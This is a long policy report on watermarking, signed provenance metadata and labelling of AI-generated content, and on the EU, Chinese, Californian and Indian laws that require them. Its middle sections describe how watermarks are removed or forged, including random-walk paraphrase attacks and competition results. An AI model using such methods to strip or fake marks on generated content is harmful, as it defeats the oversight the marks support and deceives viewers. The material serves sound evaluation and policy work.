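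Apple has tried to reduce how much of the camera's software a viewer has to trust. Its Reference Image feature, which Apple (2026) announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September, makes the signature in the image sensor itself. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that the sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. The phone's security chip adds a signature for details such as the zoom. If the owner later wants a reference image, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. Viewers can then compare it with the edited version.

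Apple also examines the raw data for signs of fraud and can revoke all the images from a suspicious sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this includes checking for photographs of screens, a common trick.

Signed records can also reveal too much. The core C2PA standard doesn't require a person's name, but extensions allow one, and the time, place and device may be enough to identify someone. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary maker enters her name and email when she installs her editing software. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, and the file's credentials could identify her even though she has used no AI. In its comments on a draft of the European code, WITNESS (2026) argued that data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal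 data in signed metadata. Apple avoids part of this problem by putting the same signature on every reference image, so the signature doesn't identify the phone.

### Recovering a lost record

If a picture has lost its metadata, a watermark can lead back to a stored copy of that metadata. The developer gives each picture a number, hides the number in the watermark and keeps the full metadata online under the same number. C2PA calls this link a soft binding, because it doesn't depend on the exact pixels as a hash does.

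The number can be fairly short. In October 2026 Google said that more than 180 billion items carried SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Numbering all of them would take 38 bits. A 136-bit message could hold three copies of the number, so the decoder could resolve differences between them by majority vote. A 32-bit message like WAM's allows only 4.3 billion numbers. The link works only while someone keeps the records online.

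The other fallback is for the provider to log a fingerprint of everything its system generates, which requires no mark. Unlike a hash, this kind of fingerprint describes what the picture looks like and changes only a little when the picture is cropped or compressed. To check a picture, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches the log for a close match.

False matches become more common as the log grows. Suppose an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any particular entry. In a log of 180 billion entries, about one unrelated picture in six would match an entry. Keeping only the newest tenth of the entries would reduce this to about one in 56, but the provider could no longer use the log to identify older pictures. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long a provider keeps entries and combining the log with a watermark. A picture that has the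 right watermark and matches the log is much less likely to be a false match or a forgery. The European code makes fingerprinting and logging optional.

### Adoption by late 2026

OpenAI and several other companies now also use SynthID, Google's watermark. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported in May 2026 a total of over 100 billion marked images and videos, along with 60,000 years of audio. If the October figure counts the same things, Google and its partners marked more than half a billion items a day between the two reports. These totals don't show what share of AI-generated pictures are marked, because nobody knows how many have no mark.

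| Company | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID on images, video and audio | Content Credentials in a growing number of AI tools, and on photos from the Pixel 10 |
| OpenAI | SynthID on images since May 2026 and on audio since July | Content Credentials on images since 2024 |
| NVIDIA | SynthID on video from its Cosmos models | None announced with SynthID |
| Kakao and ElevenLabs | SynthID, announced in May 2026 | None announced with SynthID |
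| Apple | SynthID on most edited images, promised for later in 2026 | Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro |

Leica's M11-P camera has offered Content Credentials since 2023. Google describes the Pixel 10 as the first smartphone to include them in its own camera app, and in May it announced that it was extending them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Apple's Reference Image is more limited, because the owner has to turn it on and, at launch, iPhone 18 Pro owners couldn't use it in China or the EU.

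Apple's plans for SynthID will make the watermark harder to interpret. A mark on an iPhone picture may mean only that the owner used AI to remove a stranger from a real holiday photograph. Viewers can't use the watermark to tell such an edit from a wholly invented scene unless its message or the metadata gives more detail.

Checking for watermarks has become easier. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, and it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, and that it doesn't allow bulk checks. The public has much less access to detectors for text.

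Finding no mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. OpenAI warns developers that its checker may find nothing because the file has lost its metadata, the watermark has degraded, an older model made the picture, or another company's model did. In Uravation's count of 31,734 images that users wanted to check, only 5.8% had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, photography or editing. People may be more likely to check suspicious pictures than ordinary ones, so these percentages could be quite different for the web as a whole.

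| | Watermark | Provenance metadata | Fingerprint log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Often survives cropping, compression and screenshots | Lost in a screenshot and in many uploads and conversions | Works after small edits, until the provider deletes the entry |
| Information carried | A yes or no, or a short message | A detailed history of the file | Whatever the provider stored with the entry |
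| Privacy | Little risk unless the message identifies the user | Can expose a name, place or device | The provider keeps a record of what people generated |
| Cost | Extra computing for every file, and support for old marks | Little computing, but every program in the chain has to support it | Storage and searches that grow with the log |
| Who can check | Anyone with access to the detector | Anyone with compatible software | The provider, and anyone it allows to search |

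## Testing whether a mark can be relied on

Developers usually test their own watermarks, under conditions they choose. A newspaper, court or regulator that wants to rely on a mark needs answers to five questions.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the mark survive ordinary handling? | The share of marks a detector finds after everyday edits |
| Does it survive deliberate removal? | The share that skilled people can remove without spoiling the content |
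| Can someone forge it? | The share of forged marks that the detector accepts |
| How often does the detector err? | The false positive rate, including on edited files |
| Who can run the detector? | Whether outsiders can check a result, and how many files they may test |

### Ordinary handling

In Google's own tests, its SynthID-O watermark survived everyday edits to pictures almost perfectly. The results of such tests depend a good deal on which edits are chosen. Gowal and colleagues point out that many researchers try each edit at only one strength, although a neural network that copes with a picture rotated by 90 degrees may fail on one that is slightly tilted. For their own tests, they chose edits that people can easily make on a phone or in a social media app.

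Sound can be harder. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared three audio watermarks after various kinds of damage. All three survived resampling and clipping, but white noise, a steady hiss, caused trouble:

| Watermark | Marks found after added hiss | Unmarked recordings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaMark | 99.7% | 15.1% |
| AudioSeal | 52.0% | 0% |
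| WavMark | 6.6% | 0% |

DeltaMark, the paper's own method, looks best if one ignores the last column. Its detector wrongly flagged only 1.1% of clean recordings, so the hiss caused most of the false alarms. A tester therefore has to damage unmarked files in the same way as marked ones.

Watermarks in text are even more fragile. OpenAI's textGrain watermark was detectable in only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words were changed, according to the headline of Rijo's report.

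### Deliberate removal

In 2024 the AI conference NeurIPS hosted a competition to remove watermarks from images, with an advertised prize pool of $7,000. Its two tracks differed in how much entrants knew about the watermarks. The organisers scored entries on how many watermarks they removed and how well they preserved the images, according to NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* (2024). The competition drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that, on average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images while keeping visual quality high.

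This is strong evidence that skilled people can defeat leading research watermarks. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary users can do, because these were the best of 298 teams and they received feedback on their attempts that a real attacker might not get.

There is much less evidence about watermarks that companies use. *MarkNull* (2026), by its own account the first study of a commercial image watermark's resistance to removal, tested SynthID-Image on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 model. The watermark withstood one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The researchers could not use Google's official detection code, so they checked the results through the Gemini chatbot, which may have added errors. Twenty pictures are also too few to establish how often an attack succeeds, since one that succeeded on all 20 might still fail on one picture in seven.

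Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible, and that they mainly aimed to make attacks by people without inside access too expensive to carry out at scale.

### The argument that removal is always possible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is strong in this sense if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably harming the content. A weak watermark resists only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits.

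The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original. The altered version can have a different meaning. If the original is a student's essay, any essay that would earn the same grade will do. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking work is no harder than producing it, so a model that can write a good answer should also be able to grade one.

It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes, that a reasonable share of them preserve quality, and that a long enough series of them can lead from one good answer to any other.

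The attacker then makes one change after another, keeping only those that preserve quality. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the original text. The developer chose the secret key without knowing what changes the attacker would make, so the final text is no more related to the key than text written by a stranger. The detector will flag it only as often as it flags any unmarked text. A detector with few false alarms has to leave nearly all good answers unflagged, so there are many unflagged answers the attacker could end up with.

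The cost depends on two quantities:

number of attempts ≈ changes needed ÷ share of changes that keep the quality

An attacker who needs 500 successful changes must make about 1,000 attempts if half of all changes are good enough, or 5,000 if only one in ten is. Each attempt also needs a quality check.

In its basic form, the theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − f) ÷ 2, where f is the false positive rate. If f is 10%, the success rate is about 45%. The formula divides by two because this version guarantees success only if the original answer is of at least median quality. If the assumptions also hold for worse answers, the success rate can approach 1 − f, or 90% in this example.

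Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. For the green-list method, the average detection score of 200-token news passages fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below its inventors' detection threshold of 4. GPT-4 compared the altered passages with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1, and the average was −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

### Where the assumptions may fail

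Some questions have only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations. Small changes would make such an answer wrong, but developers also cannot watermark it, so this exception is of little help to them.

The idea that small changes can connect all good answers is more doubtful. Two excellent stories may have different characters and plots, and every halfway version may be nonsense. An attacker who keeps the quality high at each step could then never get from one to the other.

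In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. They made 270 watermarked texts with three different watermarks and attacked them with seven kinds of edit, from single words to whole documents.

To test whether the attacks removed all trace of the original text, they gave AI models an altered text and two possible originals. After as many as 1,000 attack steps, the models still identified the right original in all 4,555 tests. The altered texts therefore still depended on their originals, whereas the proof requires them to become independent. A text can closely resemble its original and still have lost its watermark, so this result doesn't show that the watermarks survived.

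Judging quality was also harder than the theory suggests. The best automatic judge scored 77 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human verdicts, and its mistakes add up over hundreds of steps.

Overall, the attacks removed 26% of the watermarks, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that the attacks had made worse. These averages slightly understate the risk, since an attacker would use whichever method worked best. After human review, the success rate was 49% for the most successful combination of attack and watermark, and zero for several others. The reviewers were ten volunteers, who read at most 20 texts per combination.

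The theorem remains valid, but these experiments show that it didn't describe practical attacks on text very well in 2025. The gap between theory and practice is likely to narrow. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attacks viable, and newer models are generally better at judging. The competition results suggest that removing marks from pictures was already practical in 2024.

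### Making misuse more expensive

A watermark may be useful even if experts can remove it. Zhang and colleagues themselves think weak watermarks could help keep AI-generated text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation less convenient. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, says, "Watermarking keeps honest people honest." *CLUE-MARK* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the low-quality AI pictures that fill social media. Sophisticated users might remove the marks, but people who post in bulk with little effort would mostly leave them in.

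Removing a watermark could be practical for one document but too slow and expensive for thousands. One of the attacks in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps took about six hours. A dishonest student might accept that for one important essay. At the same rate, removing the marks from 10,000 fake reviews would take about 59,000 machine-hours, which would cost nearly $120,000 at $2 an hour.

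This defence of watermarking is persuasive as long as removing a mark is slow or difficult, but it would be much weaker if somebody built a free tool that did it in seconds. A regulator could watch for this by downloading the popular removal tools every few months and measuring how often each one works.

### Forged marks

People can remove a watermark to make AI-generated content look real, or forge one to make real content look AI-generated. A politician caught taking a bribe on video could have someone add a watermark to the recording and then dismiss it as a fake. A forger could also make a company seem responsible for an offensive picture that its system never produced.

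*Reject and Report* (2026) tested forgery on a research watermark for image generators. Without any defence, the detector accepted between 75% and 99% of the forged marks, depending on the attack and the generator. A defence called SemBind reduced this to between 1% and 17%. Three other defences let through between 13% and 100%.

Forgers face some limits. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) found that a forger without inside access to the system cannot transfer a mark without a minimum amount of distortion. This helps only if the distortion is large enough to notice. Google also trains SynthID-Image to tie each mark to its picture, so that a mark copied onto another picture is less likely to work.

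A watermark that resists removal may still be vulnerable to forgery, and vice versa. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that Stable Signature, which builds a mark into an image generator, resisted forgery but not removal, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but not forgery. The paper's own method did well against both, with 99% accuracy under removal attacks and 96.3% under forgery, but other researchers have not yet tried to break it as competition entrants would.

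Android Authority's Simons wrote that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. That may be fair for accidental errors, but it is too strong when someone has a motive to deceive. A signed record from the camera is the best protection for a real photograph. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that signed metadata is the only current approach that prevents forgery.

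### False alarms

Even if no one forges watermarks, a detector that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose a website checks 100,000 items, of which 1% carry a watermark. Its detector finds 90% of the marked items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 900 marked items and 990 unmarked ones.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 marked items and 99,000 unmarked ones. If it flags 90% of the marked items and 1% of the unmarked ones, it produces 900 correct flags and 990 wrong ones. Someone accused on the basis of a flag is therefore slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

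| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged item is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 900 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

The middle row shows about the best that detectors can do without a watermark. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), found that the reported error rates of such detectors are typically at least one in 1,000.

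A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for a flag, but the detector will then miss more marks. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that finds 90% of marks with one false alarm in 100 will find only about 13% with one false alarm in a million. In the example, that means about 130 correct flags instead of 900. For the detector to find 90% again at the stricter setting, the texts would have to be nearly three times as long.

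It is also hard to prove that errors are so rare. A tester would have to check about three million unmarked items without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in a million. For some watermarks, developers can calculate the rate from the random key instead. Gowal and colleagues are wary of such calculations for images, because the detector's readings of individual bits usually don't behave like independent coin tosses. They prefer to compare each image's score with the scores of known unmarked images. With 10,000 of these, the lowest error rate they could claim would be about one in 10,000.

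Google's public detector can flag unmarked content "in very rare cases", according to its help page, but Rijo found no published accuracy rates for it. People make about a million SynthID checks a day through Google's services. If half the files were unmarked, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 500 false alarms a day, while a rate of one in a million would produce one every two days. Google should publish the rate, because users can't judge how much to trust a result without it.

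### Who can run the detector

A public detector helps attackers as well as readers. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results suggest that attackers who could see the detector's score throughout, and stop at the best moment, would have removed 36% of the watermarks instead of 26%, before any check on quality.

A private detector avoids this problem but requires trust. If a company says that its system did not make a damaging picture, nobody else can verify the claim. Even an honest company may be wrong if its detector is faulty.

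As a compromise, Google offers a public detector but limits daily use and bans bulk checks. These restrictions slow down attackers, but they also make it difficult for independent researchers to measure the error rate, since three million uploads would far exceed what the rules allow. A regulator could solve this by giving a few approved laboratories bulk access and requiring them to publish the error rates but not the methods of attack.

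Releasing the detector as downloadable software would be riskier than running it on a website, because attackers could examine its inner workings and test it without limit. Gowal and colleagues warn that this could also help attackers target related detectors that remain private.

Ideally, anyone could check a mark, ordinary edits would not destroy it, and nobody could forge it. Fairoze and colleagues report that no existing scheme meets all three conditions, but they prove that one is possible in principle. The developer would compute a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, like those in a provider's log, sign it with a secret key, and hide the fingerprint and signature in the picture. Anyone could then read them, check the signature with a public key, and compare the fingerprint with the picture.

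The fingerprint is the weak point. Fairoze and colleagues found that attackers could make the best available networks produce matching fingerprints for different pictures, and concluded that a practical version would need much more capable networks.

### Open-weight models and missing marks

Users of an open-weight model can usually turn off its watermark. Even a mark trained into the weights, as with Stable Signature, offers limited protection, because anyone with a copy of the model can retrain the weights or remove the mark from each picture afterwards. The developer can't keep a log of the output either, since it never sees what users generate.

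A law that requires watermarks only from companies running their own services will miss content from open-weight models. But holding developers responsible for every altered copy could discourage them from publishing weights at all, which would hurt researchers and small firms without recalling the models that people have already downloaded. The more sensible rule is probably to require published software to mark its output by default, though this will mainly affect people who have no reason to remove the mark.

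Because people will go on using models that leave no mark, a missing mark can't show that something is real.

Suppose a newspaper thinks there is a 50% chance that AI made a certain picture. If 60% of AI-generated pictures carry a mark that its detector recognises, and the detector finds 90% of those, it will catch 54% of AI-generated pictures and miss 46%. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a negative result is:

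(0.5 × 0.46) ÷ (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5) ≈ 32%

The result makes it less likely that AI made the picture, but a one-in-three chance is far too high for an editor to call the picture genuine. These percentages describe ordinary pictures, but someone trying to fool the newspaper would have chosen a model without a watermark or removed the mark. The probability for that person's picture should therefore stay close to 50%.

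## Requiring marks and labels by law

A law can require more companies to add watermarks and require somebody to show the result to the public, but it can't make a watermark harder to remove. Suppose an AI system generates a picture of a flooded street. One company trained the model, a second built the app, a news site publishes the picture, and a social network shows it to a million people. Legislators can put duties on any of these four.

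The model maker can add a watermark that works in every app built on its model, but it doesn't know how people will use the picture. The app maker controls the finished file, so it can attach metadata. The publisher knows whether the picture is news, satire or advertising, and so whether it needs a label. The platform can show a label to the most people, but it depends on the marks that survive the upload.

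Legislators also have to choose between a hidden mark that software can read and a label that people can see. Hidden marks are unobtrusive, so a law can require them on almost everything, but they help only if somebody checks for them. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. Visible labels inform people directly, but they can spoil a film or a joke, so a law that requires them needs more exemptions.

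### The European Union's duties

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the companies that put AI systems on the market (providers) must add the hidden mark, and the organisations that use those systems (deployers) must add the visible label.

| Duty | Who must act | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Cases where it is obvious |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; closed business systems with safeguards |
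| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime; lighter rules for art and satire |
| Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime; text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for |

The act defines a deepfake as a generated or altered image, audio recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The picture of the flood qualifies if the street exists. But as IPTC points out, the act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who posts a deepfake of a neighbour for fun therefore doesn't have to label it under Article 50, although the file should still carry the provider's hidden mark.

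All these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Deployers got no extra time to start labelling.

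The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the act uses the lower figure, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

### Drawing the line around exemptions

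Most disputes will probably be about the exemptions, which the European Commission explained in guidelines in July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. Translations had appeared by 5 November.

Providers don't have to mark output when the system only corrects grammar, fixes spelling or polishes style, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The final guidelines added translations to this list, but summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. This distinction makes sense for readers who care about who had the ideas, but it makes less sense technically, since a translation can carry a full watermark.

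The guidelines are stricter about advertising. Advertisers have to disclose when AI makes a product look different from reality. Film-makers have to disclose digital replicas of real people and effects that make actors look younger. If a work is evidently artistic or satirical, a notice in the credits or on the ticket may be enough, because the act requires that disclosure not hamper enjoyment of the work.

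For pictures, sound and video, the relevant date is when the system generated them. A deepfake generated in July 2026 needs no label, even if a company publishes it in October. For text, the relevant date is when it is published, so an article that a chatbot wrote in July needs a label if it is published in October, unless an editor has taken responsibility for it.

That editorial exemption could leave much AI-generated text outside the rule. Faegre Drinker notes that a routine or pro-forma review is not enough. But Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, ask publishers only to name who is responsible and describe their general process, not to document the review of individual articles. An inspector would struggle to tell whether an editor had read 200 articles a day or merely approved them. A simple check would be to ask for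 the editor's changes to a random sample of articles.

### The code of practice

Bontcheva and colleagues' code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, gives instructions for meeting these short legal duties. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, though national authorities may still investigate what the company does in practice. A company that doesn't sign has to convince each authority that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission expects authorities to ask such companies for information more often.

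For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, a provider has to add both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark at all. The code also commits signatories to the following:

- They keep existing AI marks in the metadata when somebody feeds a marked file into their system.
- They forbid users to remove such marks from metadata, and don't sell or promote tools for getting round hidden marks.
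- They offer a free detector and delete each file straight after checking it.
- If they replace a detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks.

Providers may restrict detectors for plain text to experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because their results are less reliable. Detectors for other content must be open to anyone who might see that content. Independent researchers get free access with no volume limit, which could finally produce outside measurements of error rates. Google, which bans bulk checks on its public detector, is among the signatories.

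Checking a picture with every company's detector in turn is tedious, so signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a standard way of sending queries, build a joint detector, or add a "signpost", a small public mark that indicates which detector to use. A signpost requires few resources, but anyone who can read it can also check whether they have erased it.

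The code is weakest on how well a mark has to work. It lists a demanding set of edits that marks should survive, including cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and filming a screen, and it requires providers to test against deliberate removal and copying, but it sets no minimum score. Until common benchmarks exist, each provider tests against its own and can argue that its results match the state of the art. OpenAI's text watermark is mostly undetectable once somebody has changed a quarter of the words, and the code leaves it unclear whether that is good enough. The Commission could still require every provider to publish its detection and false positive rates for the same set of edits.

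For visible labels, the code offers three free icons built around the letters "AI". One adds "generated", one adds "modified", and the basic version leaves room for other details. In user tests across several member states, icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. A video label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so a short clip is likely to include it. Audio needs a spoken notice at the beginning, and an article needs a label near its headline or at the top.

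### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and around half were small, recently founded companies. The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section, with some organisations on both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. Amazon, Apple and xAI are not on the list, but this does not prove that they refused to sign. The law applies to them whether or not they sign.

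Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, Meta and Google criticised the wider labelling rules even as they signed. Google warned that more regulation in an unsettled technical field could work against Europe's aim of becoming more competitive. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence that companies want legal certainty than that they agree with the rules.

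### China, California and India

Three other governments have made different choices.

| | European Union | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Article 50 of the AI Act | Labelling measures of 2025 | AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | Information technology rules, as amended in 2026 |
| Start | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 for AI providers; 1 January 2027 for large platforms | 20 February 2026 |
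| Hidden mark | Images, audio, video and text | Metadata in generated files; watermarks optional | Images, audio and video from systems with over 1 million monthly users | Metadata and an identifier, where feasible |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text | Content that could confuse the public, including text | Provider must offer one; the user decides | Realistic synthetic images, audio and video |
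| Platforms | No duty in Article 50 to find or label users' content | Check uploads and label them | Keep provenance data and show it | Large ones ask uploaders, check the answers and label |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Set by other Chinese laws | $5,000 per violation, for each day | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

The laws differ mainly in who must show the label to the viewer. China and India give much of this work to platforms, while Europe gives it to the organisation that publishes the content. California requires large platforms to display the provenance data they find, but lets the user choose whether to put a visible mark on the content itself.

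A Chinese platform sorts uploads into three groups. If the metadata records that AI generated a file, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI generated the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated. This third label catches some content that has lost its marks, but a genuine photograph may also get a warning if a detector wrongly flags it.

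China's technical standard is also the most specific about appearance. The label text on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side is long, and a sound recording can be labelled with a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. A user may ask for a file with no visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider then keeps a record for at least six months. India's October 2025 draft proposed much more intrusive labels, covering at least 10% of a picture, but the final rules require only that labels be prominent.

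India's penalty gives platforms a strong reason to label too much content. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its protection from lawsuits over what users post, whereas an unnecessary label on a real video does it very little harm. A regulator could check for over-labelling by counting how many labelled posts are genuine.

### Whether labels reach viewers

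Several steps have to work before a mark helps anyone. If 90% of generated pictures carry a mark, 60% of those marks are still readable after upload, and the platform displays a label for half of the readable ones, viewers will see a label on only 27% of generated pictures.

Evidence from before the European duty took effect suggests failures at more than one step. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*, examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and only 18% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. These percentages count generators rather than images, so the share of images adequately marked or labelled could be higher or lower, depending on a few very popular services.

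Platforms did little better with the marks they received. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video, but it was fair because the file carried the metadata that platforms had promised to support.

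The news site Indicator ran a larger audit in the same month. It published 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. Both tests are more than a year old and predate the duties in Europe and California, so neither shows how platforms perform now. Somebody should repeat them with the same mix of tools and platforms, because a rise from 30% would be some of the best available evidence that the laws had worked.

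A weak point in Europe's rules is that the code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata and offer labelling tools. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks and lists deepfake labels as one possible measure, but this leaves them more discretion than a direct duty would. Platforms also have a commercial reason to be slow to label AI content. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly when people know that content is AI-generated, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

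### What labels do to belief

The European code states explicitly that a label concerns a item's origin, not its trustworthiness. Readers don't keep the two apart.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether or not it was true and whether or not AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed the label meant that AI had written the article without human help, and they lost less trust when told that AI had played a limited part.

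Labels on pictures cause a similar problem and a worse one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims, as legislators hope, but also less likely to believe true ones. When some pictures had labels, people were also more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made pictures. They seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

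Earlier work on fact-checking shows the same pattern. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. The effect disappeared when some true headlines also had a mark showing they were verified. This suggests that laws on AI labels would work better alongside signed records from cameras, so that people would treat a picture with neither as being of unknown origin instead of genuine. The experiment used fact-checkers' verdicts, though, and a camera's signature doesn't show that a picture's caption is true.

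Labels also do little to reduce the influence of an argument or a strong impression. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference, although most people believed the label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many people who saw a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

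These were online surveys with made-up posts, and people scrolling through a real feed may pay much less attention to labels, so the size of the effects is uncertain. But the pattern is a problem for legislators, because labels reduce trust in honest publishers somewhat even when what they publish is true, while a publisher who ignores the rule may gain some trust. Labels that say "modified" or "AI-generated illustration" instead of just "AI" should reduce the distrust, since much of it came from readers assuming the most extensive use of AI.

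### Free speech and privacy

In the United States, opponents argue that mandatory labels are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are more lenient about commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome.

A hidden mark recording that a company's product generated a file looks much like a factual disclosure of this kind, but a visible label that the state forces onto a citizen's political satire does not. California required such labels on parody in a separate law on election deepfakes, and the text had to be at least as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, objected that the label would fill his screen. A federal judge,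 John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

California's AI Transparency Act is easier to defend because it requires large AI providers to embed the hidden mark but lets users decide whether to add the visible one. The duty it places on platforms is more open to challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its feed as expression, so a platform could argue that the state is dictating part of its message. The state's best reply is that the platform only passes on a fact already in the file.

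Anonymous authors have a different worry, that a mark could identify them, but none of these laws requires a mark to do so. California forbids detectors to reveal personal provenance data, and the European code asks providers to leave private information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. India's unique identifiers pose a greater risk, because a number that identifies only a file can lead to a person if the company keeps a record of who generated it. A short limit on how long companies may keep such records would remove most of the risk.

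### Small firms and trivial edits

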